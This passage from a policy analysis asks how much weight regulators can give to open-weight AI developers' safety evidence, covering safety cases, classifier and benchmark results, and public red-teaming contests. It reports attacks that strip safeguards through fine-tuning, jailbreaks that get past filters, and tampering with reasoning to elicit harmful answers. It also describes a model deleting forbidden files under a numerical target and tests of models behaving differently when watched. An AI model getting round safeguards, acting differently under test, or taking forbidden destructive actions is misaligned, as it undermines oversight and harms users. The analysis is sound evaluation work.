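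Their result assumes that the sender knows the truth and that the receiver understands the sender's interests. But a developer may not know what people will be able to do with its weights after a year of modifying them, and a regulator can only guess how much commercial pressure the developer is under. A company can therefore be sincere and still tell the regulator very little. A company is easier to believe when it speaks against its own interest, as Meta did when it told NTIA that it could not patch a released model.

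If other people can check a developer's test results, those results are better evidence than claims that can't be checked, and silence can be informative too. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who foresees this does best to disclose the true number. By the same logic, a regulator should assume the worst about any test whose result a developer leaves out.

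Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about a salesman who can report or withhold each piece of data about a product, and suggested that the model could also describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. But the conclusion depends on conditions that rarely hold for open weights. In Grossman's model, the seller knows the quality of the goods, and buyers can check the seller's claim after the sale and enforce a guarantee if it is false. A regulator who learns after a release that the developer's claim was false cannot recall the weights.

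In Milgrom's model, the buyer also knows when the salesman is withholding information, but a regulator who doesn't know which tests a developer ran can't distinguish a hidden failure from a test that was never run. Milgrom mentioned the case in which the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has, but did not explore it. Developers also sometimes have good reason to withhold information, since the details of a weapons-related test might help an attacker.

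Milgrom analysed a sale in which the buyer has time to consider only a few results. The salesman reports the best ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Officials could make the same assumption about developers' filings if the government had published a list of the tests it expected to see. Without such a list, which Meta called premature, officials can conclude little from a missing score.

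### Four questions for any program

For a program to be strong evidence, an unsafe release must be much less likely than a safe one to produce the same report. Four questions help a regulator judge whether that is so:

- Did the developer test what it released, including the modified versions other people could make?
- Could the test have failed?
- Who decided what to publish?
- Could a bad result have changed the release?

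Passing a test of refusals is not evidence that a release is safe, because a model that refuses dangerous requests only until someone fine-tunes it will pass as easily as a safe model does. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say developers should instead assess what a well-resourced person could extract from the weights. OpenAI had told NTIA much the same. Ordinary prompting can only set a lower limit on a model's worst behaviour, so testers have to tamper with the weights to estimate how much worse it could get. Few people can do this work on the largest models, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. The framework also recommends that developers repeat the relevant tests after any significant change to the model or how they release it.

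Requiring developers to publish every result would not settle whether their tests could have failed. An example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* helps to show why. A judge starts out 30% sure that a defendant is guilty and wants to reach the right verdict. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and can choose what kind of investigation to conduct, but must report its full outcome.

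Suppose the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it will incriminate the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so a judge who convicts on even odds will convict all 60, twice as many as are guilty. This happens even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and hears every result. A developer that designs its own safety test can likewise choose one that passes a convenient number of unsafe models.

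A developer's safety program is stronger evidence that a release is safe if the developer sets a clear pass mark in advance. Without one, a company can present almost any outcome of a red-teaming exercise as good news. It can say the program works if testers find fifty flaws, or that the model is robust if they find none.

**Who decided what to publish.** *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reasons to disclose selectively in the documents that accompany their models, and suggests outside audits as a remedy. Promises to inform governments may not help much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework under which the developer would tell governments about models with critical capabilities but decide for itself what to include.

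*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter terms for independent evaluators who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. The evaluators would control the text of a detailed public report. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The proposal mainly concerns companies' internal use of AI, though the same terms would suit a test of weights before release. The paper also considers weaker options, including a bare statement that a review took place. In the invented example, a statement like that raised the regulator's confidence by one percentage point.

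**Whether a bad result could have changed the release** affects the evidence as well as the outcome. If a developer publishes only models that pass a test, the release itself shows that the model passed. In the example, a regulator who trusted such a commitment could go to 0.92 without seeing the report. The release is not evidence of the result if the developer would have published anyway.

Several AI companies have written policies of roughly this kind. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes their two main parts. The company says in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and it commits to adding protections or stopping if a model reaches them. Critics say these thresholds are too vague for outsiders to verify. For example, OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with certain weapons, which reasonable observers could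 interpret differently.

Tse and colleagues' framework calls for developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses one of its red lines, and to release less dangerous models in stages or to selected users. It gives GLM-5.3, developed by the Chinese company Z.AI, as an example of a careful release. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then broadened access, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A bad result could therefore still have affected the release. But Z.AI co-wrote the framework, and its account doesn't establish that a bad result would have stopped the release.

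### Safety cases

Someone still has to turn the answers into a judgement about the release. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe enough in the particular setting where people use it. The developer normally writes it before a major decision, and someone else reviews it. In some industries, including nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence.

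A safety case sets out the objectives the system must meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence for that argument and the scope within which it holds. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds. Even if a developer used the best available tests, it must explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable. A developer that says only that it runs a safety program leaves out this explanation. By this standard, Meta gave NTIA a collection of evidence rather than a safety case.

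The safety case format lets a reviewer ask each of the four questions. The scope should identify the model and the modifications that the argument covers. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case whose evidence includes the evaluations' methods, results and code, so a reviewer could look for tests that were too easy. Pistillo proposes that companies commit to writing safety cases at set milestones and choosing their protections based on them, which would make a bad result more likely to affect the release.

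Critics object that safety cases create false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and to review properly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also warn that a regulator using its own judgement may sometimes approve a poor one. A developer can be as selective in a safety case as in any other document, unless the reviewer can see the underlying records.

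Open weights make the scope especially hard to define. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, people use the model through an online account, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to the company's staff. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and the software around the model, plus some further training. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. A developer that has published its weights can also prepare a new case, but it can't withdraw the model if that case fails. Its original case would have to cover whatever people might do with the weights for as long as the model still added to the risk. That period may be short if stronger open models soon replace it, but the developer would have to argue that too.

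## Free safety classifiers and benchmarks

Meta has published technical papers on two tools it cited to NTIA, the classifier Llama Guard and the benchmark CyberSecEval, so outsiders can judge both in some detail. Llama Guard filters a language model's inputs and outputs. CyberSecEval tests the model itself, which makes it the better candidate for evidence about released weights.

### How Llama Guard works

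Llama Guard is itself a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how Meta made the first version by training its smallest Llama 2 model further on labelled examples. An application sends Llama Guard a block of text containing:

- a numbered list of harmful categories, with a description of each
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's
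- the conversation
- the format for the answer.

Llama Guard labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, lists the codes of the categories it violates. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question should be labeled "safe" and the reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning. The application can then act on the label, for example by blocking the reply.

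The first version of Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. A business can substitute its own list without retraining the model. To make that possible, Meta sometimes removed a category from the list during training and relabelled the text that violated it as safe, so that Llama Guard would check only for what the list covered. The filter therefore doesn't protect people from harms that nobody thought to list.

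### Meta's results

Meta took prompts from an Anthropic dataset, used one of its own models to write replies, and asked its in-house red team to label both. It trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 examples and tested it on the rest.

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with moderation tools from OpenAI and Google. Their measure combines the share of flagged text that is harmful with the share of harmful text that the tool flags. A perfect tool scores 1, while a tool that flagged text at random would score about 0.48 on Meta's prompts, because 48% of them were harmful.

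| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's, prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard scored much higher than the other tools on Meta's data, but Meta had trained it on examples from the same batch, labelled by the same people under the same rules. The other tools followed different rules, and Google's had no category for weapons. On OpenAI's data, OpenAI's tool scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, but Llama Guard overtook it with a score of 0.872 after Meta added a few examples to Llama Guard's instructions.

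ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real conversations with chatbots, is the fairest of these comparisons because none of the three tools had trained on it. Llama Guard came first again, but its lead over OpenAI's tool shrank from 0.181 to 0.038. (The drop in everyone's scores means less, because this measure tends to fall when harmful examples are rarer.)

Meta had few examples of the dangers that most concerned NTIA. Llama Guard's weapons category covered guns as well as biological and chemical weapons, but it contained only 166 prompts, about 40 of which would have been in the test set. Llama Guard scored 0.798 on the weapons category, compared with 0.927 on criminal planning.

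### Later versions and independent tests

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. The newest version among the filters listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark published in August, is Llama Guard 4, from 2025. It can judge images as well as text, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper about a rival filter.

Other developers give away similar tools. Google released ShieldGemma in 2024, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. OpenAI's filter comes without a default policy, so users have to write their own.

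Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 filtering systems from 17 developers. None of the three sells filters, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. They used 1,100 harmful prompts, 300 harmless ones, and a similar set of prompts paired with replies. Results for four of the filters were:

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful replies caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
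|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba), strict setting | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 82.3% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The averages combine very different results across subjects. Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of the harmful replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 53% of those about scams and other manipulation. ShieldGemma 2B, a very small model, caught 58% of the weapons prompts and none of those about cyberattacks. Some of the misses probably reflect different definitions of harm. Waibl and colleagues counted plagiarism and spam as harmful, for instance, but a company may not have built its filter to block them.

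A filter's score also depends on how familiar the test is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters, including versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and used some prompts that came from no public benchmark. In at least one comparison, performance was 57.2% lower on the new prompts, possibly because developers had trained their filters on the published ones. Policy length also matters for gpt-oss-safeguard, which did much better in *SafePyramid* (2026) when testers had picked out the relevant rules than when it had to apply a whole policy.

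False alarms may discourage businesses from using a filter. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter with Llama Guard 4's rates would catch about 70 of the 100 harmful requests in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 2,000 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms could easily be half or double that, since the 2% false-alarm rate comes from only 300 prompts.

### Why a filter says little about released weights

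Even an accurate safety classifier protects people only where someone runs it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful outputs, and the businesses using it handle 60% of the traffic from a model's ordinary deployments. If harmful outputs are equally common across those deployments, the classifier stops 54% of them (0.9 × 0.6). It stops none of the harmful outputs produced by someone who downloads the weights and runs the model without it.

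In this example, adoption matters more than accuracy. Improving detection from 90% to 99% would raise the share of harmful outputs stopped from 54% to 59%, while extending the filter from 60% to 90% of traffic would raise it to 81%. The true share could be lower than 54%, because businesses that don't use a filter may be careless in other ways. If harmful outputs were twice as common in unfiltered traffic as in filtered traffic, the filter would stop only 39% of all harmful outputs.

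A regulator would therefore want to know how many deployments use Llama Guard. When people run Meta's models on their own machines, Meta can't easily find this out, and download counts don't show how many people switched the filter on. Its researchers have instead assumed that businesses will use filters. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) wrote that Meta expects application developers to add them "as a matter of best practice", and therefore judged the overall risk to applications with the filters in place.

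That assumption is fair for a bank building a customer service chatbot, but not for a criminal. Wan and colleagues partly recognised this, saying that Llama Guard and monitoring could reduce the risk of phishing with "benevolently hosted" models, meaning those run by a responsible company. For everyone else, they relied on marginal risk, arguing that Llama 3 was unlikely to be more dangerous than models already available. They also expected real attackers to get past Llama Guard even where it was running.

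Free filters are more useful against accidents, such as a programmer accepting insecure code from an AI assistant, because the user isn't trying to evade them. Every model that Wan and colleagues tested as a coding assistant suggested insecure code, in 31% of cases on one test. They cite a Microsoft figure that AI had written 46% of the code that users of its Copilot assistant uploaded to GitHub. Meta offers a free filter for insecure code, called Code Shield. When Meta staff manually checked the scanner it uses, they found that the scanner had caught 79% of the insecure code and that 96% of its warnings were correct.

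Ordinary chatbots can also benefit from safety classifiers. Llama Guard 4 caught 89% of harmful replies about self-harm in Waibl and colleagues' test, and that protection could matter a great deal to a distressed person using a small company's chatbot.

Open weights also let other people build better filters. NVIDIA trained one on top of Meta's Llama 3.1, using more than 500,000 examples. It caught 87.6% of the harmful prompts in the same test, far more than Meta's own filter did. This is evidence that open release can improve safety tools, but it doesn't show how dangerous Llama 3.1 is without them.

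### What CyberSecEval measures

The first CyberSecEval, from 2023, had two main tests. One asked a model to complete or write a program where an insecure answer was likely, then used a scanner to check the result for known bad practices. The other measured how often a model agreed to help with a cyberattack, using requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Wan and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 3 405B, the largest of Meta's models in July 2024. Its completions were insecure 30.6% of the time, about as often as those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (29.8%). The Llama 3 models refused requests for help with attacks about as often as comparable models. Adding Llama Guard 3 to check both prompts and replies cut the 405B model's compliance with such requests by about half, but the system then refused 10% of borderline requests that it should have answered.

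Meta released a second version of the benchmark in 2024, adding tests of whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input, will run malicious code, and can exploit flaws in small programs. The third version covered eight risks, with new tests of whether a model could write convincing phishing messages, help people hack, or carry out an attack by itself.

The newer tests suit open weights better, because they measure what someone could do with a model rather than whether it refuses. For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 without safety training, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. Human graders rated the 405B model's persuasiveness at 2.62 out of 5 and GPT-4 Turbo's at 2.90. In the attack simulation, Llama 3 often found open ports and sometimes spotted vulnerabilities, but every attempt to exploit one failed.

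These results are lower limits on what the model could do. Wan and colleagues did not train it further for hacking or give it elaborate tools, and they acknowledged that a skilled attacker might get better results from it. A Google project called Naptime had already achieved scores up to 20 times better on CyberSecEval 2 by building software tools around existing models.

### The study of human hackers

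CyberSecEval 3 also tested whether Llama 3 405B made people better at hacking. Of 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed the experiment. Half were experts in attacking computer systems. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal.

Each person spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer with only a search engine for help, then an hour on a different computer with a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3. Both computers were rated easy on the training website they came from, and the researchers randomly chose which one each person attacked first. They recorded how many of four phases people completed, from scanning the network to taking full control, and how long each phase took.

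With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main report on the models, summarised this as "insignificant uplift" for both groups.

That phrase could mislead an official who took "insignificant" to mean "small". Wan and colleagues said that people's results varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. If five of the 31 novices had succeeded only with the AI and two only without it, and the AI had made no difference to the rest, success would have risen by about ten percentage points. The result would still be insignificant on a standard test, because a split at least that uneven occurs 45% of the time by chance.

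The likelihood ratio introduced earlier roughly measures how strong such a result is as evidence. If the model gives no help, a study with the usual 5% false-alarm rate finds no significant effect 95% of the time. Suppose the same study would miss a worrying amount of help 70% of the time. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, and a regulator who was 80% confident in the release should move to 84%. If the study were large enough to miss that amount of help only 10% of the time, the same result would justify 97% confidence.

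The order of the two hours makes the 22% hard to interpret. Everyone used Llama 3 second, so they may have done better because of what they had learned in the first hour. But some sessions ran late, and people may have done worse because they were hurrying to get to meetings. Half of the participants should have had the AI first.

Even so, a company can learn things from such a study that outsiders can't. Meta gave hackers an unmoderated model and watched them use it before anyone else had the weights. It described its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment, and published the code for the automated tests. It also reported unfavorable results, including that Llama 3 405B was better than every other model tested at exploiting flaws in small programs, beating GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20%.

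But 62 employees working for an hour can't show what a determined group could do in a month, and the result applies only to a model from July 2024.

### Safety scores that track general ability

A benchmark can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues examined whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are safer or just more capable.

They started with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They put each test on a common scale, then used a standard technique (principal component analysis) to find the weighted total on which the models differed most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s adjusted score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is that test's weight, the model's capability score is

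$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}w_j$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
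|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

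For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 0.675, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general ability more strongly than ability tests usually correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general ability. A developer could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety.

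The paper also gives the example of Google DeepMind, which reported scores on the questions with clear answers in BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a measure of safety. Those scores rise with ability (a correlation of 0.77), and BBQ's creators included these questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues used two standard formulas on the same questions to measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other had a correlation of 0.20.

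A good objection to this study is that a property can matter for safety and also improve with ability. People who ask a chatbot for medical advice are safer if it gives fewer false answers, whatever the reason. A high correlation with ability still undermines the claim that the developer did something special for safety. Ren and colleagues also accept that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

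The figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks Ren and colleagues counted. They included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because researchers use it to study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Most people would call it a test of ability, and leaving out such benchmarks would lower the proportion. A benchmark that misleads when comparing different models can also still be useful for comparing two ways of training the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that developers often ignore such conventions about which comparisons a benchmark is used for.

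Their criticism does not seem to apply to CyberSecEval's original test. Wan and colleagues found that larger models tended to write more insecure code, so a developer can't expect to improve its score just by making its model more capable. The tests of hacking ability resemble WMDP, which Microsoft cited to NTIA. On such tests, a more capable model looks more dangerous unless its developer has done something to prevent that.

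### Whether anyone relies on published benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities or companies. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, records of how customers used the product, and complaints, rather than published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often publicised benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and another worried that benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety.

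Some of the five did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and only one had kept his up to date. He said a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because developers will then train their models on it. This creates a dilemma for regulators, who want tests to be public so that anyone can rerun them, but also private so that developers can't prepare for them. CyberSecEval 2 reduced the problem by generating new programs for models to attack.

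Five interviews can't establish what the industry does. Li and colleagues found their participants mainly through their own contacts, and the participants' benchmarks dealt with subjects like bias and mental health rather than hacking. Meta seems to have treated CyberSecEval differently. It told NTIA that it used the benchmark to reduce the risks of a coding model before release, and it had published three versions of the benchmark by July 2024. Still, the interviews suggest it would be useful to ask any developer that cites a benchmark to a government what decision it made because of the score.

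### Handing the standards to MLCommons

A developer can make its tools more credible by giving up control of the standards behind them. Meta wrote the list of harms for the first Llama Guard itself, noting that no standard list existed. For Llama Guard 3, it used categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added one for misuse of tools that let a model run code. *Protect* (2025), a paper about a rival filter, describes Llama Guard 4 as following the MLCommons list too. A common list lets outsiders compare filters on the same terms and prevents a company from defining harm as whatever its own product detects best.

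The consortium is not fully independent of Meta, which belonged to its AI safety working group. A common list of categories also does not make the results independent, because a filter trained on the categories a test uses has an advantage like the one Llama Guard had on Meta's own data. Someone other than the developer would still have to write the prompts, keep them private, run the test and publish the scores, whether good or bad. An outside evaluator can also have a stake in the results. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, which compares 24 filters, comes from a company whose own products top most of its categories.

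Waibl and colleagues did most of this themselves. They wrote or checked the prompts, and they based part of their list of harms on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives the list some public authority. Even so, they almost favoured one developer by accident. In their first run, a small model from Mistral scored 97%, well ahead of the rest. They suspected that it was picking up on the style of the test prompts, some of which another Mistral model had generated. After they had those prompts reworded, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. A consortium that builds its tests with a member's models could have the same problem.

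### The four questions

Llama Guard's scores do not answer the first question, whether the developer tested the model it released, because they measure the filter and not the model. A perfect score would be a good reason for a business to install the filter, but not for a regulator to approve the release of Llama 3.

CyberSecEval 3 does better because Meta tested Llama 3 itself, in some cases without its safety training, though it did not train the model to be better at hacking, as an attacker might. It is less clear whether Llama 3 could have failed the tests. Wan and colleagues mostly compared it with other models rather than with a fixed limit, so it could pass by being no more dangerous than they were, even if all of them were dangerous. In the human study, Llama 3 could have given novices even a moderate amount of help without the researchers detecting it.

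Meta decided what to publish, but it released the automated tests, so outsiders can check much of its account. They could do so only after the weights were public, because Meta released the paper alongside the models.

It is hardest to tell whether a bad result would have changed the release. The paper's recommendations are about which filters companies should add when they host Llama 3. A regulator could learn much more from a repeat of the human study if the developer specified beforehand how much help to novices would be too much, and recruited enough participants to detect that much help.

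## Public red-teaming events, prize challenges and bug bounties

Meta's study of human hackers relied on 62 of its own employees. A public event can bring in thousands of people the developer did not choose. That appealed to the companies that supplied models for the 2023 DEF CON contest. According to CyberScoop, they were struggling to test at scale and recruit diverse testers by themselves.

### DEF CON 2023

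The contest lasted two and a half days. Each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Contestants attacked the models by typing messages to them, whereas hackers usually use code and hardware (Michigan Public, 2023).

Nobody needed a model's weights to take part. The organisers' report, as quoted by the website OODA Loop, describes the event as a test of "closed-source API models", meaning models that people use through a company's interface. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 a month earlier, but contestants used it, like the other models, through a testing platform built by the data company Scale AI. They therefore tested Llama 2 much as if it were a closed product.

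Meta overstated the attendance to NTIA, but the event's thin coverage of each topic matters more. The 2,244 hackers who came held a little over 17,000 conversations with eight models on 21 topics, an average of about 100 conversations per topic for each model.

According to ITPro Today's summary of the findings, contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules and very easy to make them state falsehoods. The first result is mildly reassuring about the refusals that companies had trained into their models. But nobody at the event could fine-tune the models, so the result does not show how long those refusals would survive fine-tuning.

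The report's authors included people from Google and Cohere, which had both supplied models. They said they had done their analysis independently, and they showed the report to the event's corporate, government and civil society partners before publishing it. Specific changes to models are hard to trace to the event, and Meta named none when it told NTIA about the hackers' work.

### DEF CON 2024

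A year later, hackers at DEF CON attacked a single model, the Allen Institute's OLMo, and could earn money for what they found. CSET (2024) called this event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. Participants had two days to write "flaw reports", each showing that the model behaved in a way its documentation ruled out. According to *To Err is AI*, the organisers had deliberately filled the documentation with claims OLMo could not meet. They then told a packed room that the hackers would find no flaws.

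The 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, assessed whether each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the documentation. The panel paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available. One security engineer earned $2,350, nearly a third of the amount paid.

A language model's answers vary by chance, so a single bad answer may be a fluke. The panel wanted evidence of a pattern. It sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they gave only one example of a known kind of failure. On the first day, it began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic ones. It soon stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them.

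The event's software recorded every prompt and every answer, so participants could not show the panel only the model's failures. The panel checked the records behind several reports and found that they contradicted the participants' claims. Few developers open their own tests to this kind of check by outsiders.

OLMo is one of the most open language models, but the event made little use of that openness. Most participants worked through a web page, and the organisers acknowledged that people lacked the tools for automated attacks and for methods that use the weights. The organisers had also combined OLMo with WildGuard, the Allen Institute's free safety classifier, so participants were attacking both. Most reports described ways round the safeguards.

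While reading the reports, the panel found that WildGuard was running on a looser setting than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the flaws therefore depended on how the organisers had connected the two models. Someone who downloads OLMo may connect them differently or leave WildGuard out.

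The immediate changes were to the documentation. OLMo's broad statement of purpose could be read as supporting its use for legal advice, and a policy researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel rewrote the documentation to exclude this use. *To Err is AI* argues that the change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The paper gives no measurement to support this, and lawyers who don't check a chatbot's citations may not read its documentation.

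Judging a model against its documentation also lets a developer reduce the number of flaws by promising less. That does some good if businesses read the promises, but it doesn't change the weights. The participants also found jailbreaks that the Allen Institute had not accounted for, and the institute expected to use them in the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

### OpenAI's challenge for gpt-oss

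Entries for OpenAI's challenge closed on August 26, 2025, three weeks after the company published the weights. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), a different test informed the decision to release the models, in which the company's own staff fine-tuned the larger model to be dangerous.

Entrants could inspect the weights of the contest's model, gpt-oss-20b, which gave them far more access than the hackers had in 2023. But the contest's rules, copied in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), barred them from retraining the model or altering its weights, which is the attack that most clearly separates open weights from a closed service.

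Each team could submit up to five findings. The rules listed nine topics, including deception, sabotage, misuse of software tools and behaving differently when tested. The list did not include help with making weapons. Seven judges, three of them from OpenAI, scored each finding on severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. Ten teams would win $50,000 each.

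More than 5,900 people joined, but only about 600 submissions came in. Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, won one of the prizes with University College London. Its team studied gpt-oss-20b as an agent, with the model using tools and passing tasks to other copies of itself. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the team's paper, describes how they split the agent's work into 29 actions so that they could attack each one. One type of attack worked 67% of the time on the agent and never on the model alone. Holistic AI has a commercial interest in this finding, but it is useful to anyone building an agent, and a test of the model alone would have missed it.

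In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a danger that needs no attacker. They gave gpt-oss-20b ten files, told it to try its best to delete 90% of them, and forbade it to delete the three important ones. It behaved riskily in about 70% of runs. When they asked it to delete "most of the files" instead, the problem disappeared. The 70% is a rough figure, because they made only ten runs for each arrangement of the files and the results ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the file names. Programmers who know about the problem can avoid giving the model numerical targets, or keep important files out of its reach.

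ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, is unusually candid about how shaky such results can be. ndurner received an honourable mention for work on whether the model behaves differently when it seems to be under test. Results varied greatly between the companies that host the model, and between one run and the next. Statistical tests led ndurner to reject some findings that had looked convincing. One chart in the submission even used the wrong baseline and so reversed the direction of an effect, which ndurner corrected afterwards.

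OpenAI promised to publish a report at the end of the challenge, along with an open set of test data based on findings its judges had validated. Many entrants have published their own work, but it is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise. In April 2026, its Hugging Face page listed 13 datasets, and none of the ten displayed came from the challenge. The company may have released the data elsewhere.

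Jen Weedon, who has led red-teaming and safety work at technology companies, commended OpenAI for inviting outsiders in but questioned the contest's terms. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) points out that OpenAI asked for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. This matters because a duplicate of a known flaw scored zero for novelty, so a model with many familiar faults and no new ones could look good in the results. Weedon wanted OpenAI to report which findings led to changes and which it only documented.

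### What finding nothing proves

Testers found flaws at all of these events, so nobody can cite them as evidence that the models are safe. But developers report clean results from other tests, as Google did for its weapons-related tests of Gemma. A formula often called the rule of three gives the most that such a result can prove.

Suppose a model fails on any one trial with probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is

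$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If testers see no failures in $n$ trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $3/n$, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Even if a model at DEF CON in 2023 had no failures in its roughly 100 conversations on a topic, its true failure rate on that topic could have been as high as 3%.

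An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a model with a failure rate at the 0.3% limit has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At that rate, an attacker who tries as many times as the testers did will probably succeed, even though the testers did not. Someone running open weights at home can make all those attempts unobserved.

Lin and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-20b show that standard testing can miss harmful answers that a model is reasonably likely to give. They first took one answer to each of 30 harmful prompts and found none harmful, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. They then used a program to search through the answers the model was reasonably likely to give, and it found harmful answers to two of the 30 prompts. When they also tampered with the input format and the model's written reasoning, as anyone running the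 weights can, the search found harmful answers to 73% of the prompts.

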